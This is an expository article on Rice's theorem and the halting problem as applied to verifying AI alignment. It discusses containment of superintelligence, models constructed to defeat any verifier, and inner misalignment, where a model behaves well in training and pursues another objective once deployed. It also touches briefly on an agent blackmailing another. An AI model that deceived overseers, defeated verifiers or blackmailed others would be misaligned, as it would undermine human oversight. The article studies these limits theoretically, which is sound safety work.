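# Rice's theorem and the verification of AI alignment

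## The claim and the terms it uses

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, is a result in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do. It rules out any general method for telling, from a program's text, whether what the program computes has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that no program has. Writers on AI safety have applied the theorem, and the older results behind it, to the question of whether anyone can verify that an AI model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend.

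The claim is that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether the model satisfies a non-trivial alignment property. An alignment property requires a model's output to be acceptable under some fixed standard, whatever input the model receives. The property is non-trivial if some programs meet the standard and others do not. AI models are programs, so Rice's theorem applies, and any checking procedure must give a wrong answer for some model or never give an answer for it. The claim does not rule out checking a particular model, or every model of some restricted kind.

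*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim most explicitly. It stresses that no method works for an *arbitrary* model, but that developers may still be able to build particular models with guarantees. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) had already argued from computability theory that strict containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, would require simulations that are infeasible even in theory. As part of this argument, it proves that no algorithm can decide whether running an arbitrary program on given data will harm people. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes that proof and notes that it covers only arbitrary programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment,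 Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and holds that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems that are not general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related claim about capability, using Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it has artificial general intelligence.

The claim matters most to people who may have to state formally that a model will never do a specified thing, such as a regulator, an outside auditor or a company's release committee. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes such a person as a gatekeeper who must decide, from the code alone, whether each small program written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read all of the code and can take as long as necessary, but no method always ends in the right answer. Full access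 to a model would therefore not remove the difficulty. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) counts undecidability among the reasons to think alignment unsolvable, but describes the results as worst-case results that limit the prospects of a general procedure without implying that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Programs and the halting problem

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine. It has a finite list of instructions and a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads the symbol on one square of the tape and, depending on that symbol and its current internal state, writes a symbol, moves along the tape and changes state. The model is simple, but a Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A programming language or device is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory,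 it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Python and Java are examples of Turing-complete languages.

A program's text is a finite string of symbols, so one program can take another as input, as a compiler does. A program can even take its own text as input. On some inputs, a program may run forever and return nothing, so the function it computes has no value there. Mathematicians call such functions partial.

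Melo and colleagues treat an AI model M as a sequence of bytes that, when a computer runs it on input bytes i, returns output bytes o, so that M(i) = o. For a language model, the input and output are both text. For a robot, the input might be sensor readings and the output a motor command. The theorem itself doesn't establish whether this treatment suits real neural networks, which run on machines with finite memory.

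The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, eventually stops. No algorithm answers it correctly in every case. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual short proof.

1. Suppose that there is a program H which takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and returns "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not.
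2. Use H to write a new program q. On input p, q runs H on the pair (p, p), to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H returns "yes", q goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", q stops at once.
3. Now run q on its own text. If q halts on q, then H returned "yes" for the pair (q, q), and q went into the loop, so it does not halt. If q does not halt on q, then H returned "no", and q stopped.

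Both cases lead to a contradiction. The only questionable assumption in the construction of q is that H exists, so H cannot exist. The argument is also constructive, which matters for verification. For any program offered as a solution to the halting problem, the argument shows how to build a particular q on which that program gives the wrong answer or no answer.

Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem". Popular accounts credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find that the paper contains neither the problem nor this argument, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing did prove, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a program will ever print a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem, since one can translate each into the other,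 and Hamkins and Nenu think a qualified credit to Turing is reasonable.

### Decidable and confirmable questions

A question about programs is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. Decidability concerns a whole class of cases. A single program either halts on a given input or does not, and a person who studies it may well find out which. Some single cases are still hard. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle replaces the stop in a program of this kind with a forbidden action, to give an example that no gatekeeper can currently clear.

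A weaker notion is the confirmable, or semi-decidable, question. A question is confirmable if some algorithm eventually outputs yes in every true case and never outputs yes in a false one, though it may run forever in false cases. Halting is confirmable because an algorithm can run the program and output yes if it stops. If the program stops after 4,000 steps, the number 4,000 is evidence that anyone can check by running the program for that long.

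No algorithm can confirm non-halting in every case where it is true. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, contrast this with halting. A program that halts has a finite run, and that run is the witness. A claim that a program never halts is about infinitely many steps, and no finite record of the run covers them all. A person may still have a proof for a particular program, such as one whose only instruction is to repeat itself. But if an algorithm could confirm non-halting in every case, we could alternate its steps with those of the algorithm that confirms halting. One of the two would eventually return yes, so together they would decide the halting problem.

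### What Rice's theorem states

The theorem needs two more terms. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so that two programs computing the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. With these terms, the modern statement is short:

**Rice's theorem.** Every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.

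If a property is semantic and non-trivial, no algorithm can read a program's text and, for every program, stop with the correct answer about whether it has the property. Applying the theorem requires checking only these two conditions, not constructing a new proof. *Rice's Theorem*, a Grinnell College course text by Peter-Michael Osera, applies it this way to show that no algorithm can tell whether a Turing machine accepts no input at all.

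Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, originally stated the theorem for the set of values that a program produces, whereas later authors usually state it for the function from inputs to outputs. For any property that some of these sets have and others lack, Rice concluded that "there exists no effective general method for deciding" from a program whether its set has the property. Rice immediately added that special methods will exist for particular functions. Many later restatements omit this remark, and much of the disagreement about AI models depends on it.

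### The judge function and the DELETE example

To apply the theorem to alignment, someone must first express the standard of acceptable behaviour as a program. Melo and colleagues call this program a judge function, J. It takes an input i and an output o, always stops, and returns 1 if o is acceptable for i and 0 if it is not. A model M has the alignment property for J if J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i on which M returns an output.

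Melo and colleagues require the judge J to be non-trivial, meaning that J returns 0 for at least one pair of input and output, and that every input has at least one output for which J returns 1. The second requirement ensures that a model can answer every input and still be aligned. Given an input i, such a model could compute J for each possible output in order and return the first that J accepts.

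Using a judge J separates two problems that the word "alignment" often covers. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing J so that the outputs it accepts are the ones people want. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define it as matching the training objective to the programmers' goal. Melo and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the problem of whether a model satisfies a fixed J. Hubinger and colleagues use it more narrowly, for the match between the training objective and the objective of a trained model that is itself an optimiser. The undecidability claim concerns inner alignment in the broader sense and assumes that outer alignment is solved.

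A simple judge shows how the terms work. Let J return 0 if the output contains the word DELETE, and 1 otherwise, whatever the input. The model's outputs might go to a database, where DELETE erases records. J is a crude standard of conduct, since it would fail a model for explaining what the command does, but that is a fault of outer alignment and doesn't affect the logic. J meets both requirements for a judge because it returns 0 for the output DELETE and, on every input, returns 1 for the output OK.

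The property "never outputs DELETE" is non-trivial because some programs have it and others do not. A program that ignores its input and returns OK has it, while a program that echoes its input lacks it, because it returns DELETE when given DELETE. The property is also semantic, because two programs that compute the same function return the same outputs, so either both have the property or neither does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever outputs DELETE. The proof works by turning any question about halting into a question about DELETE. The theorem does not rule out verdicts on individual programs, and anyone who reads the two above can judge them in seconds.

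Having at most 100 lines of code, by contrast, is not a semantic property. Adding 200 blank lines to the two-line echo program leaves its function unchanged, but the program no longer has the property. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply, and an algorithm can check the property by counting lines. Gumbau Mezquita gives the same kind of example for Turing machines, with a limit of 100 states.

| Property of a program | Semantic? | Non-trivial? | Decidable? |
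|---|---|---|---|
| Never outputs DELETE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returns OK on every input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every output is a finite string | Yes | No, all programs have it | Yes, the answer is always yes |
| Has at most 100 lines of code | No | Yes | Yes, by counting |

The definition does not cover a program that runs forever on some input and so gives J nothing to judge. In the DELETE example, the program passes on that input, because a program that never outputs anything never outputs DELETE. Melo and colleagues prefer a stricter standard that also requires the model to stop. The theorem applies under either standard, since the property is semantic and non-trivial in both cases.

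Knowing beforehand that a program always stops doesn't help either. Rice proved that properties of the set of outputs, such as "never outputs DELETE", remain undecidable even if the checker is given only programs that stop on every input. A checker could run such a program on a single input and look at the result. But the alignment property covers every input, and when there are infinitely many, the checker can never finish testing them all.

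## The proof that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary programs

Rice's theorem already implies that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary programs, because an alignment property is semantic and non-trivial. Melo and colleagues also argue for this directly. They build a model that defeats any proposed verifier by running the verifier on the model's own code, and they show that a correct verifier would solve the halting problem. Neither argument is new mathematics, and they acknowledge that the article "rephrases established theorems in the light of AI" and that a restatement of Rice's theorem could have replaced the formal proof. The published reduction from the halting problem works for one common meaning of "aligned" but fails for another.

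### A model that runs its own verifier

Suppose that V is a correct verifier. V takes the code of a model and the code of a judge function J, always stops, and returns "aligned" or "misaligned". Melo and colleagues describe a model M′ that responds to an input as follows:

1. M′ obtains a copy of its own code.
2. M′ runs V on that code and on the code of J.
3. If V returns "aligned", M′ returns an output that J rejects.
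4. If V returns "misaligned", M′ returns an output that J accepts.

V is wrong about M′ whichever verdict it returns. If the verdict is "aligned", M′ gives a rejected output and is misaligned. If the verdict is "misaligned", M′ gives only accepted outputs and is aligned. With the DELETE judge, M′ returns DELETE after the verdict "aligned" and OK after the verdict "misaligned". Nothing in the construction depends on how V works, so no correct verifier exists. (The preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, has the verdict "aligned" in both cases, a slip that the 2025 article corrects.)

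A program can copy its own code, but not simply by containing its full text in quotation marks, because the quoted text would have to contain a further quotation, and so on without end. Quines, which are programs that print their own text, avoid this problem by storing the text of their main part as data and printing it twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks as the data. Pérez-Acle relies on a general result, Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program in any Turing-complete language can refer to its own code. Melo and colleagues add that a program running on an ordinary computer can copy its instructions from memory.

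The argument uses both halves of the condition on J. Step 3 requires some input and output that J rejects. M′ returns that output on that input, and its behaviour on other inputs doesn't matter, since a single rejected output makes a model misaligned. Step 4 requires every input to have an output that J accepts, which M′ can find by trying outputs in order until J returns 1.

Melo and colleagues say that M′ behaves like some original model M on most inputs. This is harmless in step 3 but can break the proof in step 4. If M′ copied even one rejected output from M in step 4, the verdict "misaligned" would be correct and there would be no contradiction. M′ must therefore give accepted outputs on every input in that step, whatever M does.

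### Two meanings of "aligned"

M′ always answers because V and J always stop, so the argument works however we treat models that run forever. The reduction from the halting problem does depend on how we treat them, so we distinguish the two standards mentioned earlier. Under the lenient standard, a model is aligned if J accepts every output it gives. The strict standard also requires the model to give an output for every input.

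The appropriate reading depends on the use. In the database example, a model that never answers erases nothing, but if the model has to call an ambulance, silence is a failure. Pérez-Acle treats the two concerns as separate rules, "never open the safe" and "every customer eventually gets an answer", and finds a similar pair in Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The rule about customers sets no standard for the answer's quality, so it corresponds only to the part of the strict reading that requires a model to answer.

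Melo and colleagues switch between the two readings. They count a program that only prints approved statements as aligned, which fits either reading, but they prefer the strict one because J cannot evaluate an output that is never produced. Their formal proof needs the strict reading, though they do not say so.

### The reduction from the halting problem

The proof is a reduction, which shows that one question is at least as hard as another. From any program M and input w, we can mechanically write a new program whose alignment depends on whether M halts on w. If a verifier judged every such program correctly, we could use it to determine whether any M halts on any w. No algorithm can do that, so no such verifier exists.

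In the published version, the new program simulates M and, if M halts, computes a function that has the alignment property. If M never halts, the new program is meant to compute a function that lacks the property, but the simulation never ends, so the program never returns anything. The proof therefore works only if a program that never returns anything lacks the property. This is true on the strict reading but false on the lenient one, under which the new program is aligned whether or not M halts, so we cannot learn from the verifier's answer whether M halts. Gumbau Mezquita makes the corresponding assumption explicit in a theorem about self-modifying systems, which applies only to properties that a program lacks if it never returns anything.

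The lenient reading needs a different program. The two constructions look like this for the DELETE judge, where `run(M, w)` simulates M on w and finishes only if M halts:

```
def strict(x):
    run(M, w)
    return "OK"

def lenient(x):
    run(M, w)
    return "DELETE"
```

Both programs contain the text of M and w, and both ignore their own input x. Melo and colleagues use the same letter for M's input and the new program's input, which obscures this point. The new program must run the same simulation on every input, or its behaviour on different inputs would depend on different halting questions. An algorithm can write either program without determining whether M halts, because it only pastes M and w into a template.

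Under the `strict` reading, if M halts on w, the program answers OK to every input, so it is aligned. If M does not halt on w, the program never answers, so it is misaligned. Deciding whether the program is aligned would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

For a general judge, the last line of `strict` becomes a search for an output that J accepts on input x. The search succeeds because every input is required to have an acceptable output. If some input had none, no program could be aligned on the strict reading, and a verifier could correctly return "misaligned" every time. The reduction works even if J accepts every output, because strict alignment still requires the program to answer every input, and the same construction shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program does so.

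With `lenient`, the verdicts have the opposite meanings. If M halts on w, the program outputs DELETE and is misaligned. If M does not halt on w, the program never outputs anything, so it is aligned on the lenient reading.

For a general judge J, the lenient reduction requires at least one pair of input and output that J rejects. If the simulation ends, `lenient` returns the rejected output on that input, and it can do anything on other inputs. If J accepted every pair, every program would be aligned, and a verifier could always return "aligned". The lenient reduction doesn't need an acceptable output for every input, because a program can stay aligned by never answering.

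The same choice between two constructions proves Rice's theorem itself, which covers every non-trivial semantic property. If a program that never answers lacks the property, we pick a program that has it and write a new program that simulates M on w and then behaves like the one we picked. If a program that never answers has the property, we pick a program that lacks it instead. A suitable program exists in either case because the property is non-trivial. Because the property is semantic, the new program has it whenever it computes the same function as a program that has it.

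Melo and colleagues argue that alignment is semantic because two Turing machines that accept the same "language" either both satisfy J or both fail it. This needs a small correction, because the language of a Turing machine usually means the set of inputs it accepts, and two machines can accept the same inputs while returning different outputs. For example, a program that always returns OK and a program that echoes its input both halt on every input, but only the second can output DELETE. The argument works if "language" means the set of input-output pairs, which is the function the program computes.

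Rice already proved that the difficulty remains even when a model is known to always stop. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) shows why with the example of a robot that must read the control software for a railway switch and decide whether to detain the engineer who wrote it. In the paper's construction, the new program takes an input of length n and simulates only the first n steps of M on w. In the DELETE example, this program would output DELETE if M halts within those n steps and OK otherwise. It always stops, in time proportional to the length of its input, yet it outputs DELETE on some input if and only if M halts on w. Because the program always answers, the lenient and strict readings give the same result for it, and alignment is undecidable under both.

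### Harm and containment

Alfonseca and colleagues had already used the central step in all these reductions, with harm to humans in place of a judge function. They consider a machine that runs a program R on input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. They define the harming problem as deciding, for any R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans. A function Harm(R, D) would solve it by always returning the correct answer. A second function, Control(R, D), would call Harm, then disable R if the answer is yes and let it run if the answer is no.

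To show that Harm can't exist, they define a program HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I:

1. HaltHarm runs T on I.
2. If that run ends, HaltHarm executes HarmHumans, a procedure that harms humans and takes a finite time.

A Turing machine is isolated from the outside world, so step 1 harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I. If Harm existed, then for every T and I we could apply it to HaltHarm with the input (T, I) and learn whether T halts on I. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm does not exist. This is the same construction as the lenient one above, with HarmHumans in place of the output DELETE.

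Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate R in isolation, to avoid causing harm while checking for it. The proof doesn't depend on this claim, which is doubtful because a checker can recognise some harmless programs from their code without running them.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its language has at least one operation that harms humans. The paper calls the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Since no algorithm can predict harm in every case, the paper concludes that containment in this sense is incomputable. This conclusion depends on the requirement to allow harmless actions. A strategy that disables the machine on every input is easy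 to compute and prevents all the harm in question, but it would not count as containment because it also blocks harmless actions.

HaltHarm is a single fixed program, and only its input varies. The proof therefore shows that even for one known program, there may be no algorithm that decides, for every input, whether running the program on that input is harmful. A verdict on each program as a whole would not settle this. In the DELETE example, an interpreter that runs any program it is given and returns the output is obviously misaligned as a whole, because someone can give it a program that outputs DELETE. But no algorithm can tell which inputs will make it output DELETE.

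Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, uses the halting problem to argue that developers and regulators have no general method for determining in advance whether an AI system will consistently conform to an ethical norm, although they can decide some cases. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2023) surveys further limits on what anyone can establish about arbitrary AI systems.

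### One program and all programs

These proofs show that for every verifier there is a program which it misjudges or never judges. But there is no program that every verifier misjudges. Suppose one verifier returns "aligned" for every program and another returns "misaligned" for every program. For any particular program, one of the two is right. They are useless as verifiers because we don't know which one to believe, but they show why alignment can be undecidable only for a class of programs and not for a single program.

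The program that defeats a verifier depends on the verifier. If V fails on M′, we can add M′ to a list of exceptions and have V look up the correct answer. The improved verifier is a different program, so the same construction produces a new model on which it fails. The process can't end, because a verifier with only finitely many failures would become perfect once we listed them all. Englert and colleagues note that any algorithm for the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases.

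It is easy to forget that a property that is undecidable for arbitrary programs can still be proved for some particular ones. The LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* asks whether an AI agent with another agent's source code could work out how the other makes decisions, for instance before trying to blackmail it. The post concludes from Rice's theorem that the agent could not do so reliably, and could not even analyse its own code in this way. One reply points out that a program consisting only of the instruction "return 0" provably halts, even though the halting problem is undecidable. Another mentions programming languages such as Coq, in which every program that passes an automatic check is certain to halt, although the check also rejects some programs that would have halted.

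The replies are right about single programs, but the original worry is reasonable if the other agent's designer wants to avoid detection. A designer who knows which method the reader will use can follow the recipe for M′ to write code on which that method fails. The theorem is therefore more relevant when someone writes code to defeat a verifier than when a developer tries to write code that others can check.

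*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes a similar objection to Alfonseca and colleagues' argument. It compares the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers routinely predict some consequences of running specific code, and a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues also state that some programs remain predictable despite the halting problem, and they describe formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, as a fruitful field for restricted classes of programs.

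The main disagreement is whether a highly capable AI could belong to a restricted class of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think it could not, because a machine that helps with problems such as epidemics and poverty would have to be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that an AI need not execute arbitrary subroutines, even if it outperforms people at every task they routinely face. People can simulate any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing which ones to work through, and CSER suggests engineers could make an AI's choices more predictable than a person's.

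This second reply from CSER is stronger than the point about particular programs. HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and knowing its code completely does not provide a method for predicting what it will do on every input. The difficulty arises because it runs whatever program it receives. If a system ran only programs from a class with known limits, the proof would no longer apply to it directly. Neither side proves whether such a system could be as capable as CSER supposes, which is an engineering question. CSER also concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

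Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to illustrate the difference between one case and all cases. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on the tape of all the n-state machines that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n. For any given n, some algorithm can, but its complexity has to grow without limit as n increases. In the same way, a verifier might handle all AI programs up to a certain length, but no fixed verifier could handle programs of every length.

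The proofs also do not establish how often a verifier would fail. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat their checker, and concluded that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is some evidence that troublesome programs are rare among short random ones, but weaker evidence about AI models, which are neither short nor random. Englert and colleagues warn that it is hard even to state whether an algorithm can decide "most" cases of the halting problem, since there are infinitely many programs and the proportion depends on how one encodes them. CSER's claim that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle is based on experience with code that engineers write by hand.

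### The Goldbach program

A program can be very hard to judge even if nobody designed it to defeat a verifier. Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program, adapted to the DELETE judge, checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. It finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on. If it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it outputs DELETE and stops.

Each number takes a finite time to check, because only finitely many pairs of primes are small enough to try. A programmer could write the program in a few lines, with nothing hidden in the code. On the lenient reading, the program is aligned if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving that it never outputs DELETE would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran tests of between 10 and a million steps, and the program passed all of them, but it would also have passed if the first counterexample came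 later.

Small changes to the program affect the two readings differently. One variant outputs OK instead of DELETE when it finds a counterexample. Another takes a number n as its input, checks the even numbers up to n, and outputs DELETE if it has found a counterexample and OK otherwise.

| Program | Aligned on the lenient reading? | Aligned on the strict reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches forever, outputs DELETE at a counterexample | Only if the conjecture is true | No, in either case |
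| Searches forever, outputs OK at a counterexample | Yes, in either case | Only if the conjecture is false |
| Checks up to n, then outputs DELETE or OK | Only if the conjecture is true | Only if the conjecture is true |

The original program is easy to judge on the strict reading because it either never answers or answers DELETE. The variant that checks up to n always stops, so a tester can learn its output for any n by running it. But judging it on all inputs still requires settling the conjecture.

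None of these programs is undecidable in the technical sense, and a mathematician may one day settle all of them together. Running the original program for long enough will reveal the violation if the conjecture is false, but if the conjecture is true, only a proof could show that the program is safe. A gatekeeper who must decide today can refuse to run the program as a precaution, but refusing does not show that the program is misaligned.

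## What the proof takes alignment to mean

The proofs treat alignment as a condition on outputs, and a judge function J checks that condition one input-output pair at a time. People who worry about misaligned AI often mean something else, such as a model with the wrong goal or one whose actions turn out badly. Alignment remains undecidable under most changes to the definition, though sometimes for a reason other than Rice's theorem. The main exception is a standard that tolerates rare failures.

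### Objectives and outputs

Melo and colleagues introduce inner misalignment with a case from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which a model does what its developers want during training and then follows a different objective once deployed. But they don't mention objectives in their proof.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a neural network, and the network it produces may be one too. Inner alignment, in this sense, is a match between the training objective, which programmers write, and the objective that such a network uses to choose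 its outputs, which they don't.

Their example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and both earn the same reward in training. A smaller maze shows what this means for Rice's theorem. Suppose that there are three corridors, one of which ends in a red door, and that the input LEFT, MIDDLE or RIGHT names that corridor. The output is the corridor to take, or WAIT if the input is anything else. Here are three programs for the task:

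| Program | How it chooses a corridor | Does its objective match "reach a door"? |
|---|---|---|
| Door planner | Considers each corridor and picks one that ends in a door | Yes |
| Red planner | Considers each corridor and picks one that ends in something red | No |
| Lookup table | Finds the input in a list of three and returns the entry beside it | It has no objective |

All three return the same output on every input, so they compute the same function and any judge J gives them the same verdict. Only the red planner pursues the wrong objective. "Pursues objective X" is therefore an internal property, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

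In this maze the red planner's mistake never matters, because no input can describe a blue door. If we extend the inputs to include blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the red planner will sometimes walk to the wrong place, and J will reject that output. A judge that covers every input therefore catches a wrong objective whenever that objective leads to a bad output. Knowing the objective still helps to predict what the model would do if the inputs changed or someone retrained it.

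Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective an ideal method would infer from a system's behaviour. The three programs have the same behavioural objective because they behave identically. This objective depends only on the function a program computes, so Rice's theorem does cover non-trivial questions about it.

### Internal properties can be undecidable too

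A property outside Rice's theorem may or may not be decidable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) uses "trait" for any property of Turing machines, semantic or internal. Some non-trivial traits, such as having a given number of states, are decidable. Fox therefore concludes, against Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem can't settle in general whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, and that deciding whether machines are contained or moral is not necessarily impossible.

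This is correct about the scope of Rice's theorem, but it doesn't make the harming problem decidable. The HaltHarm program reduces the halting problem to the harming problem without using Rice's theorem. For an internal property, someone has to find either an algorithm that decides it or a separate proof that none exists.

A footnote in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the easy case of whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. This question concerns the machine's actions, not its results, and we can decide it by running the machine for seven steps.

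Melo and colleagues list "ever reaches a certain internal state" among the semantic properties that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. It is actually an internal property, because a programmer can add a detour through a state q, or remove one, without changing any output. It is nevertheless undecidable, as this program shows:

```
def detour(x):
    if halts_within(M, w, len(x)):
        enter_q()
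    return "OK"
```

Here `halts_within` simulates M on w for as many steps as x has characters. If M halts on w after 4,000 steps, the program enters q on every input of at least 4,000 characters, and if M never halts, the program never enters q. An algorithm that decides whether such programs ever enter q would therefore solve the halting problem.

Every program of this form stops on every input and returns OK, whatever M and w are. These programs all compute the same function, so a program's outputs don't show whether it enters q. Melo and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the property semantic, though they are right that it is undecidable.

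The same template works for objectives. If the maze programs ignore spaces at the end of an input, inputs can be as long as we like. We can then write a program that calls the red planner if M halts on w within as many steps as the input has characters, and calls the door planner otherwise. Its outputs always match the lookup table, but it searches for something red on some input if and only if M halts on w. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program ever chooses an output by searching for something red.

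This result depends on what "pursues" means. If a system counted as pursuing an objective whenever its code contained a formula for that objective, a checker could look for the formula. Hubinger and colleagues require the system to actually run a search, which is closer to the undecidable version of the property.

### Extensions of Rice's theorem

Several extensions of Rice's theorem make it possible to prove internal properties undecidable without constructing a new reduction for each property. In *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (2021), Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang describe two earlier extensions and add their own.

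Asperti proved in 2008 that a version of Rice's theorem holds for properties that depend on both the function a program computes and how fast its running time grows. For example, insertion sort and merge sort both sort a list, so they compute the same function, but on a list of n items insertion sort takes time proportional to n² and merge sort takes time proportional to n log n. The original theorem does not cover the property "sorts lists in time proportional to n log n", because merge sort has it and insertion sort does not. Asperti's version shows that the property is still undecidable.

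Moyen and Simonsen relaxed a different condition. *Intensional Kleene and Rice Theorems* (2021) summarises their result, which applies to any property that meets two conditions:

1. There is a function f such that every program computing f has the property.
2. There is a function g such that no program computing g has the property.

Any such property is undecidable, even if programs for some other function differ on it. The self-referential model M′ shows why. If an algorithm D decided the property, a program could run D on its own code, then compute g if D returned "yes" and f if D returned "no". D would be wrong about that program in both cases.

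A company might want a model it keeps secret to have the property "never outputs its own code". This property is internal, because two programs with the same output can differ in whether they have it. A quine outputs its own code, but if we add a blank line to that code without changing the output, the new program outputs the old code and not its own. The property still meets both conditions, since every program that never answers has it, and no program that echoes its input has it, because such a program outputs its own code when given that code as input. The property is therefore undecidable.

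Baldan and colleagues generalise further by replacing "computes the same function" with other ways of grouping programs, such as by the growth of their running time. Their theorem requires that we can mechanically fix part of a program's input, even to a value that another program computes, without changing the feature we are grouping by. It also requires either an interpreter that shares the feature of whatever program it runs, or a mechanical way to add unused inputs and to join two programs with an if-test so that the joined program has the feature of whichever branch it takes.

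Running time meets these conditions on Turing machines with one tape, but machines with several tapes seem to lack a suitable interpreter. The first condition implies that the feature has no value for some program. The number of different variables that a program uses fails this condition because it has a value for every program. When a property fails a condition, this theorem can't be used, but the property may still be undecidable.

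One consequence is that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever reach a given point in its code. This holds even for flow charts whose steps can only set a variable to zero, copy a variable, copy it and add one, or test whether two values are equal. *Abstract Extensionality*, by Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, similarly extends Rice's theorem to groupings that come from program analyses.

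It is less clear whether any of these extensions covers "pursues objective X". Moyen and Simonsen's first condition would require a function that only programs pursuing X can compute. The lookup table rules this out for the small maze. For harder tasks a complete table may be impossible, but that doesn't prove that every program for the task must search. To use Baldan and colleagues' theorem, we would need a formal definition of pursuing X that settles, for example, whether an interpreter pursues X when it runs a planner that does. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by the algorithm it physically implements, which could support either answer. For now, the direct reduction is the safer argument.

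### Harm that depends on the world

A judge function must return the same verdict for the same input and output, but real harm often depends on other facts. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment. If a new pathogen later appears that relies on a closely related interaction, the same output could help someone cause harm. The pathogen might already exist without anyone knowing, so even a careful judge could have approved the work.

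We can repair the definition by holding the facts fixed. We can either describe the world in the input, as Alfonseca and colleagues do, or let J use only what people knew when the system acted. Großmann favours setting the standard in advance and compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time. Either way, J becomes an ordinary judge function, and the alignment property is undecidable if it is non-trivial.

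Unknown facts are therefore a separate problem from the computational one that Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper faces. In the protein case, a gatekeeper could have a correct proof that J accepts every output and still approve something harmful, because J left out the pathogen.

Some harm also depends on how a program runs. For example, a car's program may return the correct command to brake, but too late. Fox classes running time as internal to the program, so a judge J that receives only inputs and outputs could not detect this failure. J could detect it if the output included the running time.

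### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements can't be expressed with a judge J that checks one input-output pair at a time. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule requires a program's published report to read the same whichever of two secret memos the program receives. Suppose one program publishes OK for both memos, another publishes NO for both, and a third publishes OK for the first memo and NO for the second. The first two follow the rule, so J must accept both OK and NO for each memo. J therefore also accepts both of the third program's reports, even though they reveal which memo it received.

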